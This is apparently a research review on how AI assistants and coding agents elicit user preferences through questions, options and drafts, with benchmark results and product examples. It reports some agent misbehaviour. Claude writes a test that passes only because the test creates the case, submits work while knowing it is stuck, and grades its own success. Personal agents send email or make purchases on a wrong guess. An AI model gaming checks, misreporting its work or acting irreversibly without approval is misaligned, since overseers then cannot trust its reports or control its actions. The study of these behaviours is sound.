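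When users had three preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. One reason was that they asked about the wrong things. In one test, a traveler who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B did so only in its fifth, after asking about regions of India, dishes from one of those regions, and festivals. But the most common errors came after the user had answered, when the models dropped a preference they had learned or followed it only in part.

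Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried showing the user a draft. In a document summarization task, the assistant presented its current summary with each question, and the user could answer the question or comment on the summary. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 64–80%, depending on the type of document, to 98–100%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 67–80% to 80–98%.

The researchers consider such active users unrealistic, because people rarely stay that engaged or know their own preferences that well. The point about self-knowledge is a fair objection to the size of the gain. These simulated users knew all three preferences throughout and could volunteer one at any time, so the improvement may have come as much from their speaking up as from the draft. But reacting to a draft is less demanding than the researchers suggest, because people only have to recognize what matters to them, not recall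 it.

Real shoppers also revise their requests unprompted, unlike the users described so far. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with users who do this. The team, from the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities, used a catalog of 3.28 million real products. In one scenario, a customer with a small apartment asks for "something useful for my kitchen", later mentions having little counter space, rejects an appliance as too big, and then changes the budget. A judge model assesses whether the conversation ends in a workable purchase, so there is no single correct item.

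GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the seven general models, at 71%, and the average was 54%. The judge also scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on several skills. Conversations in which the customer gave up early scored only slightly lower than the others on asking good questions (1.25 compared with 1.43), but far lower on keeping track of what the customer wanted (0.23 compared with 0.98). The judge could see how each conversation had ended, which may have affected its scores. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the assistants lost customers more by mishandling their answers than by failing to ask good questions.

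Showing more options can also make the assistant's task harder, because each example that makes a shopper aware of a new preference gives the assistant one more thing to track, and perhaps an earlier statement to discard. Yang and colleagues built an assistant that keeps an explicit record of the customer's current requirements, checks its claims about products against the catalog, and blocks recommendations based on preferences the customer has since changed. It succeeded 82% of the time.

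Most of the models in these four benchmarks are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may explain more and forget less. Saracay and colleagues have released CoShop as a software package so that others can test newer models, but its page lists no results for them. The package's default simulated shopper also uses a different language model from the paper's, so anyone comparing a new score with the published ones would first have to change that setting.

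## Training a writing assistant to offer options

Instructions did little to make the shopping assistants explain features or bring up ones the shopper hadn't mentioned. Developers can also train a model to draw out what its users want, but the usual training method works against this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare several replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. The raters usually judge only the next reply, so they don't see how a clarifying question improves later ones.

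### Why raters prefer a complete answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this leads raters to favor "complete but presumptuous answers" over questions. Data from real raters give the idea some support. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven sets of ratings for features that predict which reply raters prefer. In one widely used set from Anthropic, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions won about 7 percentage points more often than other replies, after adjusting for length. This is a correlation, and some of the questions may have been bad ones.

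*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated. The ratings were related at least as closely to length, formatting and the language of refusals as to text measures of the qualities people had said they valued, such as factuality. Ratings like these are a rough guide to whether a reply helped the user get closer to what they wanted.

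AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, also give lower scores to replies that ask questions. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a language model scored replies to underspecified requests out of 10. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, and replies that answered several possible interpretations averaged 8.48. The judge therefore scored alternatives well when the reply looked complete.

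*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined a set of AI-generated preferences and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers trained a small model on this data and compared it with people giving emotional support. As training continued, the model's clarifying questions came less often at the points where a person had asked one.

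Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that AI assistants in chat logs from the same period asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as people playing the assistant in another dataset. But the AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the people, and users corrected them in 18% of user turns, compared with 3%. The tasks differed between the datasets, so the comparison is rough.

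### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Zhang and colleagues let raters see the answers that follow a clarifying question before judging it. Suppose five people ask who won the football championship, and three mean American football while two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three of them. If the assistant asks which sport they mean, each person can reply, and the assistant may satisfy all five. The question is rated higher than the direct answer only if the final answers satisfy more people. The direct answer wins ties, so the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

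The researchers used simulated users and trained three small models to answer factual questions. The method improved the match between the models' answers and the ones users expected by 4% to 5% compared with ordinary preference training.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole conversations. To score a reply, the method continues the conversation several times with a simulated user and averages the scores of the continuations. A continuation scores higher for completing the task and engaging the user, and lower for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation.

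In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately, but the function also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't wanted. The user corrected it, but the resulting code still failed. CollabLLM first asked which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its code passed every test. An AI judge rated the ordinary model's first reply as more helpful, but CollabLLM's questions scored higher on the measure that accounts for later turns in the conversation.

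CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline, but the starting scores were low. The share of problems solved rose from 11% to 13% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in math. In a study with 201 people writing documents, 57% of those who used CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also finished about 10% faster. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Others complained that it asked for information they had already given.

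Deciding when to ask remained difficult. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Later methods try to reward both the timing and the content of a question. *When and What to Ask* (2026) subtracts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that doesn't address missing information, and gives up to 1 point for a question that does. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. They found that models given only an instruction to clarify either asked about everything or asked vague questions.

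All these methods assume that the user can answer. CollabLLM's simulated writer, for example, could answer almost any question about tone or structure because it had a finished article as its target. A real writer may know only that they want a "unique" tone.

### A simulated user that finds out what it wants

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models to help users who haven't yet worked out what they want. Its simulated user has a set of *intents*, which are requirements for the finished piece, arranged in trees from vague to specific. One tree might go from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a tabby cat".

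The researchers built the trees backward from finished work. For each story from a Reddit writing forum, a language model listed its distinctive features, rewrote them in more and more general terms, and arranged the resulting intents into trees. A typical piece had about 27 intents in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the links and judged that about 86% joined two intents about the same aspect of the work.

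In one test conversation, the simulated user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the CEO. It would turn out to want a cyberpunk setting and a plot about stolen technology, but it couldn't say so at first. Suppose that both intents branch from "a high-tech world", which the user already knows it wants. What it can say about the setting depends on how far that intent has developed:

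| State of the "cyberpunk" intent | What the simulated user might say |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered | The setting doesn't feel right, but I'm not sure why. |
| Emerging | Could it be somewhere grimmer, maybe a city? |
| Discovered | Make it cyberpunk. |

The user can discover an intent only after discovering the one above it, although a single reply can reveal several levels at once. The user discovers an intent if the assistant writes something that satisfies it or asks about it specifically. Asking "Would you like a cyberpunk setting?" can therefore reveal an intent, but "What kind of setting would you like?" can't, because the user has no answer yet. CoPref's shoppers have a similar difficulty with features they need to see or have explained.

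Near misses also help. Each intent has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every related but wrong alternative counts for 0.25 toward it. Suppose the threshold for "cyberpunk" is 0.6 and the first draft takes place on a space station, which leaves 0.35 to go. If the next reply offers a moon colony and an undersea lab, they add 0.5, and the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging. The threshold then resets, and further near misses can move the intent to discovered. This imitates how people narrow down what they want by seeing alternatives they don't like.

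The rule also favors replies with several alternatives. A reply with one near miss has a 25% chance of moving a fresh intent forward, while a reply with three has a 75% chance. So the simulated user benefits from options partly because its designers assumed that real people do.

### The reward and the training stages

A reply earns one point for each intent it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for length:

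reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1)

Length is measured in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Suppose the assistant outlines three versions of the fugitive story in 450 tokens, and one of them reveals both the cyberpunk setting and the stolen technology. The reply earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A 900-token revision that reveals nothing earns −0.65.

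The penalty stops growing at 1,250 tokens and never exceeds 1, the value of a single discovery. In one comparison, removing it made conversations only 2% longer and slightly increased the number of intents discovered. The reward doesn't require the assistant to describe what the user would give up by choosing each option. A model can earn the full reward by showing three story outlines without mentioning that one would need a much longer story.

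To create training data, Kim and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations about 500 stories, and did the same for news articles and for simple drawings written as code. At each turn, two OpenAI models each wrote a reply. One of them, GPT-4.1, had instructions to explore ideas with the user. The reply with the higher reward continued the conversation. The researchers then trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in up to three stages:

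1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learns to imitate the winning replies.
2. *Direct preference optimization.* The model learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.
3. *Online reinforcement learning*, for Qwen only. The model writes several replies of its own and learns from their rewards.

GPT-4.1 wrote 73% of the winning replies about stories, so the first stage mostly trains a small model to copy how a bigger one explores.

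### What the training changed

Kim and colleagues tested the models on 100 new stories. The discovery score is the share of intents the user had discovered by the end, excluding intents that either every model or no model revealed. The satisfaction score is the share of the most specific intents that the final story met, according to an AI judge.

| Model | Discovery | Satisfaction | Tokens per conversation |
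|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 38.2% | 30.0% | 3,090 |
| Llama, instructed to help users discover intents | 37.7% | 26.4% | 2,970 |
| CollabLLM (trained from Llama) | 37.3% | 28.0% | 2,930 |
| DiscoverLLM, Llama after two stages | 42.4% | 28.4% | 2,770 |
| Qwen, original | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3,410 |
| Qwen, instructed to help users discover intents | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3,010 |
| DiscoverLLM, Qwen after one stage | 34.9% | 31.0% | 1,590 |
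| DiscoverLLM, Qwen after three stages | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2,050 |

Qwen revealed more intents after the full training than with instructions alone, and its conversations were about a third shorter. Llama revealed more intents after two stages of training, but its final stories satisfied slightly fewer of them than the original model's did. Helping a user discover a wish doesn't guarantee that the model will carry it out. For news articles, the best of the trained Llama models revealed no more intents than the original.

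The same instructions helped Qwen and hurt Llama. Kim and colleagues explain that Qwen responded by offering concrete options, while Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the user couldn't answer. They also attribute CollabLLM's low scores to unanswerable questions, but they designed their simulated user to be unable to answer open questions.

Other tests also support the method. The researchers replaced the language model behind the simulated user, let it consider every part of the task at once, and tripled the value of near misses. DiscoverLLM's lead over the best alternative stayed between about 3 and 4 points. In a version of CollabLLM's test, where the user has a complete goal from the start, DiscoverLLM produced documents closer to that goal than CollabLLM or the original Llama did.

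Training on stories also helped with some other tasks. Kim and colleagues tested the story-trained Llama models on 50 examples of travel plans, data charts, research abstracts, image prompts and web page components. The version trained only on pairs of replies scored 54.6% on discovery, compared with 48.8% for the best alternative and 45.3% for CollabLLM. Results depended on the training stages. For travel plans, the version trained only on pairs scored 63%, the original Llama 58% and the version with both stages 55%. There were only ten travel plans, so this order could easily change.

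### Always revising and always offering alternatives

For the story about the fugitive, the original Qwen wrote a draft, and the user replied that it was unsure about the setting and the technology. Qwen kept revising the same story, changing minor details. DiscoverLLM also began with a draft, but after a similarly vague reply it offered three distinct directions. The user recognized in them what it wanted, and the next draft combined the cyberpunk setting with the stolen technology.

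To see how common this was, Kim and colleagues labeled each turn as divergent (several options, or questions) or convergent (a single piece of work) and looked at sequences of three turns. In 91% of the original Qwen's sequences, all three turns were convergent. After the first training stage, the model kept offering alternatives when it should have developed one, and all three turns were divergent in 43% of its sequences.

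This doesn't work well because users discover some of their intents only by reading a developed draft. A user might need to read a cyberpunk scene before realizing that the narrator should be less sure of herself. After all three stages, the model had the most balanced pattern and also revealed the most intents.

An AI judge that scored how well each model engaged the user missed this problem. It gave the version of Qwen that kept diverging 90 out of 100 for interactivity, the highest score of any Qwen version, even though that version revealed the fewest intents. Developers who trained for that score would get an assistant that seems collaborative but rarely settles on anything.

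### What 75 writers thought

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen, the instructed Qwen or DiscoverLLM. Among DiscoverLLM's users, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the instructed version. If each group had 25 people, one more person gave that rating to DiscoverLLM than to the original. DiscoverLLM's users were also happier early on and took no longer to finish.

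Some participants said DiscoverLLM seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. Participants who used the original model also called its writing generic. Some complained that the instructed model wasted time before starting to write, which is consistent with its low score.

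The study measured satisfaction and time, not whether people ended up with a clearer idea of what they wanted. Satisfaction can be misleading. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. People were more satisfied when the assistant asked questions, but they also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error about something the assistant had asked about. Offering options might have a similar effect, but this experiment tested only questions.

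It is also unclear whether DiscoverLLM uncovers preferences or helps to create them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence than their simulation allows. They found that only four people reversed a preference in the 75 conversations, but someone who accepted the assistant's first suggestion and stuck with it wouldn't have reversed a preference either.

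### Options that are too alike

Kim and colleagues blame their models' low scores partly on a lack of variety. Even when a model offered several options, they were often too similar to help. Showing a writer three versions of one story with different names loses the benefit of variety, just as showing someone three nearly identical flats would.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that this problem is widespread. On open-ended requests, a model tends to repeat itself, and different models tend to give similar answers. Asking a second assistant may therefore add fewer new ideas than a user hopes.

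Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than it seemed. The earlier work had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Much of the similarity disappeared once they allowed for this, though some remained. They also rejected the earlier claim that any solution had to come from training, because changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

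The kind of variety matters as well. Movva and colleagues compared two sets of replies that people had rated. One set came from 21 models, with settings that made their output more random. Those replies differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered. The other set came from a single model told to write four replies reflecting diverse values. These differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget choices. To learn about a user's budget, an assistant should therefore deliberately generate options that differ in price, instead of answering the same request several times.

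Preference training can remove some of this variety. In the second set, recommendations off the beaten path won 7 percentage points less often, and recommendations that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often. A model trained on these votes will probably make such suggestions less often, even to the minority who would have picked them. Standard training also gives the model little sign that people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found that the usual scoring models scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed.

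The same researchers trained scoring models to predict the spread of people's ratings as well as the average. These models were better at recognizing replies that divide people, though far from reliable. The researchers proposed using the models to remove divisive examples from tests and to handle such examples separately in training. An assistant could also use the predicted spread to decide which requests call for options.

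More variety isn't always better. DiscoverLLM did relatively poorly on news articles because it offered alternatives to conventions that nearly all such articles share. The user had to settle those before DiscoverLLM could discover more specific preferences.

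## Coding and personal agents deciding when to offer a choice

A user can read a draft within minutes and ask for a different one, but a coding agent may work for much longer before its user sees anything. A design decision it makes at the start shapes everything it builds afterward. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before realizing that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking the user at the second step could have prevented this.

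That mistake would at least be visible in the finished report, but others stay hidden until someone uses the software in a new way. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, the developer Roland Leth (2026) describes building an app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude planned to keep each user's categories in the app's settings, a natural choice that would work on a single device. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the categories wouldn't have either. Moving them into the app's main data model raised further problems, such as how to handle deleted categories and how to keep track of the default category if someone renamed it.

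Leth supplied only the question, not a missing fact about the app. Leth knew to ask it from having built apps that sync before, and a user without that experience would probably have approved the plan. Leth complains that a plan reads equally well whether the agent considered a choice carefully or just used a default. Reviewers tend to correct such a plan's details and leave its overall shape alone. Leth therefore recommends asking the agent for options and their trade-offs instead of a solution.

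### How coding agents present choices

Several coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that Claude Code's version lets users edit and approve the whole plan at once, because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude asks multiple-choice questions especially often in this mode. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar feature, which lets the agent pause its research and present options instead of guessing.

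OpenAI's agent, Codex, has had stricter rules about questions. A January 2026 revision of its planning instructions, preserved in a public copy of the code, allowed it to ask at most five times, and only when it was stuck on a decision that would materially change the plan. It could not ask "should I proceed?" Another revision made the question tool available only in planning mode, so an agent that discovered a new trade-off halfway through the work could no longer present it as a multiple-choice question. Either rule may have changed since.

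These products also ask permission for certain actions. In its automatic setting, Codex edits files in the user's project freely, but OpenAI's documentation says it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run commands that use the network. It always needs approval to use a connected tool labeled destructive. These rules depend on the type of action, not on how much a decision matters. Storing categories in the settings is an ordinary edit to the project, so it wouldn't trigger a request for permission.

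### How often Claude Code stops, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were getting longer, and by January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

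| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
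| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Offering a choice was the most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, not of all turns. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also approved actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

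We can't tell from usage logs which questions Claude should have asked but didn't. If Leth had approved the original plan, the session would have looked smooth in the log. We also can't tell whether the approaches Claude offered differed in ways the user cared about. Users who interrupted to make corrections had noticed a problem, but we don't know how many others missed one.

Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the staff intervened less because Claude needed less help. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same considerations when judging the work as when doing it.

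### Whether agents notice missing information

Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail to ask a needed question, because the researchers know what they removed from each request. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write vaguer versions of 500 software problems reported on GitHub. Agents received either the full or the vague version and could question a simulated user who knew the full one. The researchers told agents either that they could ask questions or that asking was critical to success.

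| Model | Instructions | Didn't ask about a vague request | Asked about a complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions allowed | 44% | 8% |
| | Questions critical | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Questions allowed | 81% | 0% |
| | Questions critical | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Questions allowed | 57% | 46% |
| | Questions critical | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

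With stronger instructions, Llama asked about nearly every request, and Qwen never asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer vague requests but began asking about some complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. When the researchers required every model to ask about the vague requests, Sonnet 4's success rate on them was 89% of its rate on complete requests, and Llama's was 54% of its own. The agents could therefore use the answers, but they often didn't ask. The vague versions left out more code and error messages than real vague reports do, so the missing information should have been easier to notice.

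In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle missing information that becomes apparent only as the work proceeds. Each of the 300 tasks had three to five such gaps. In one, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without a definition of "quick". When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39% and 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% on the database tasks and from 67% to 1% on the software tasks.

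The benchmark is deliberately strict. An agent fails if it misses even one gap, so an agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find them all only 13% of the time. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but only 35% in the software tasks. In 45% of one group of Claude's failures, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do better when they have to clarify the job first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Agents questioned a simulated client for as long as they liked, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 of the 100 programs passing every test. For two smaller models, the researchers also measured what the conversation contributed:

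| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for Luna, and 52% for GLM. But the agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

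Li and colleagues also gave the simulated clients the final requirements at the start, so an agent could learn them all by asking and didn't need to show the client anything. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have discovered the later requirements by seeing unfinished work.

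### When an interruption is worth its cost

An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing expected losses. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes and a question would take 5. If the agent's best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, continuing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. That is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 3 minutes, and the agent should continue. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of error is 5/60, or about 8%.

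Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version of this rule to language models. The agent lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and works out which action it would take after each one:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

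The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth asking. In the example with a 20% chance of error, a reliable answer removes the expected 12-minute loss, so the question has a net value of 7 minutes. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is about the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to test agents by calculating how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

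Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. They compared it with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough. The rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler policies for each task. But in a further test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties for asking a question. At the highest penalty, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

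Questions also vary in how much they demand of the user. Choosing between two labeled options might take ten seconds, and explaining a company's refund policy might take ten minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore penalizes a question more if it is demanding or if the agent could have avoided it, for instance by looking up the answer. An hour of an agent's time may matter less to the user than an hour of their own. If the user values 60 minutes of agent work the same as 15 minutes of their attention, a 20% chance of error is an expected loss of 3 minutes of their attention, and the agent shouldn't interrupt.

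A question becomes less valuable as work proceeds. Suppose the job takes 60 minutes and the user would notice a mistake only at the end. Asking at the start could save all 60 minutes, but asking after 50 could save only the last 10. With a 20% chance of error, asking that late would save 2 minutes on average, which is less than the time lost to asking.

Gulati and colleagues measured this decline by giving agents the missing information at different points in a task. In one set of short tasks, agents that didn't know exactly what they were supposed to produce succeeded 40% of the time. Telling them a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but waiting until 30% raised it only to 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. The decline was much slower in coding tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never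 learned it. These figures come from about 20 combinations of task and model in each set, and they don't account for the effort of redoing work.

The researchers also let three models ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

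### The dimensions an agent never considers

The rule fails when the agent hasn't thought of the dimension that matters. Suppose an agent planning Leth's app considers only how quickly the categories load and how much code each design needs, and believes the settings are best on both. It hasn't considered syncing, so it assigns zero probability to the user wanting the categories on two devices. The expected loss from ignoring that possibility is then 0 × 60 = 0 minutes, so the rule never calls for a question about it.

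Changing the other numbers doesn't help. The expected loss is still zero if the mistake would waste 600 minutes instead of 60, and even a five-second question takes more time than it appears to save. In practice, the agent wouldn't make this calculation at all, because a question about syncing wouldn't be on its list. Dong and colleagues gave their agents a predefined set of questions and actions to test only the decision to ask, and left open-ended dialogue for later work.

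An agent could allow for this by estimating how often it overlooks something. Suppose one in ten of its past plans missed a consideration that took an hour to fix. Its expected loss from unknown omissions is then 6 minutes per plan, even though it can't name them. But this estimate doesn't help it choose what to ask, and a general question such as "Anything else?" brings out little, as Bond and colleagues found with students. If showing the user a plan with some alternatives would reveal half of these omissions, it would save about 3 minutes on average, so it would be worthwhile if the user needed two minutes to look at them, but not if they needed five.

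Agents can also look for missing dimensions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information do the most harm in software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions. An agent that had learned from many projects that syncing often causes trouble would consider that it might in the next one. *CONTRA* (2026) writes programs based on different answers to a possible question, runs them, and checks whether they behave differently. If they don't, the agent can skip the question. This identifies ambiguities that affect the result, but only under the conditions the agent tests. If it tested on only one device, both ways of storing the categories would behave the same.

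### Assumptions, early drafts and pauses

An agent can interrupt the user less by listing its assumptions and continuing to work. "I'm storing categories in the settings, so they will stay on this device" takes a few seconds to read, and a user with two devices would probably object. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes messages that explain what an agent is doing from messages that make it wait for a reply. Users differ in how often they want each, and some agents may rely on stored preferences to avoid asking.

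An agent can list only the assumptions it has identified. The statement "I'm storing categories in the settings" would help Leth, who knows that settings may not sync, but not someone who doesn't know this. Asking the agent to compare two designs might work better, because describing what each gives up could lead it to consider syncing for the first time. None of these tests measured whether that happens.

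Comparing options doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistake. Leth and Claude decided three times, in different forms, how the app should respond when a user reached the last step of a process without answering a required question. The app's screens made this impossible. Claude wrote a test for it, which passed only because the test itself created the situation. Choosing among three well-described responses would have made the mistake harder to notice, because all three would have assumed that the app needed to respond.

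Showing an early draft lets the user react to something concrete while it is still easy to change. For an app, this might be a rough version to try on a phone and a laptop before the agent builds the rest. The agent has to decide how much to do before asking. When Trinh and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.6 from looking at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, so an agent that asks everything before it starts will miss most of what it needs to know. An agent that waits until it has built something may have wasted the work. Planning modes are a reasonable compromise because they let the agent explore before asking without changing anything, but they can't reveal problems that appear only when someone uses the software.

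Agents should also pause before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending an email to a customer. These pauses needn't be frequent. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But it judged each action separately, and a series of reversible edits can add up to a design that is hard to replace. An agent that pauses only for irreversible actions would have stored Leth's categories in the settings without pausing. It would do better to pause before any decision that a lot of later work will depend on.

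### Always-on personal agents

In the fall of 2026, several companies introduced personal agents that act without waiting for a request. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, describes using Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and discusses an agent from the startup Instinct and Anthropic's planned Duet. These agents monitor a user's email, calendar and to-do list, decide what to bring to the user's attention, and sometimes suggest actions. Siegler found the reminders useful, especially for tedious tasks that people put off, but warns that people will get annoyed and turn off an agent that interrupts too often.

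The makers emphasize this initiative. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, told The Economist that the agent works the way "we all want AI to act". It contacts new users to tell them what it can do, which helps people who don't know what to ask for. But users also rely on such agents to decide which choices to offer them. A user who asks for a flight knows to expect a decision, but may never learn about an invitation that the agent ignored without telling them.

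Siegler considers permission essential, but reports that many early adopters already let their agents do some tasks automatically. A personal agent's mistakes can be harder to fix than mistakes in a coding project. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, so a wrong guess could result in an email to a colleague or a purchase before the user notices.

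Anthropic has described when Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, should check with the user. In one example, the agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit or what other rules might apply, so it might ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Users can also set permissions for each type of action. For example, they can let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

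Both are requests for permission that show the user no alternatives. The traveler might prefer to pay the excess themselves or ask a manager for an exception, depending on how much they care about the money, the time or the attention it would attract.

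## Assistants that remember preferences and stop showing the choice

An agent that asked about an over-limit hotel charge on every business trip would soon annoy the traveler. If it remembered that the traveler prefers to pay the excess, it would need to ask only once. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new memory system for ChatGPT in June 2026, begins its list of signs of good memory with the ability to carry something a user has said once into later conversations.

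An assistant that remembers a preference saves the user time by not presenting the choice again. If the preference doesn't fit a new decision, the user may never find out, because the assistant no longer shows the alternatives.

### Turning answers into lasting rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that learns a user's preferences in a short conversation and saves them as written rules. It starts with about ten example requests, each with several possible actions. For "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", the actions might be to bring iced green tea, water or coffee. A language model looks for ways the actions differ, such as temperature, and asks about those for which the user hasn't yet stated a preference. It stops after ten questions, or sooner if it judges that it has enough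 information, and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

CLIPR then follows the rules and tracks how often the user agrees with its decisions. If its accuracy drops unusually far, it may ask another question. It adopts revised rules only if they would have done at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks, using simulated users with fixed preferences. The table shows how often the system picked the action the user preferred. One alternative, GATE, also asks the user questions but uses the raw conversation instead of writing rules.

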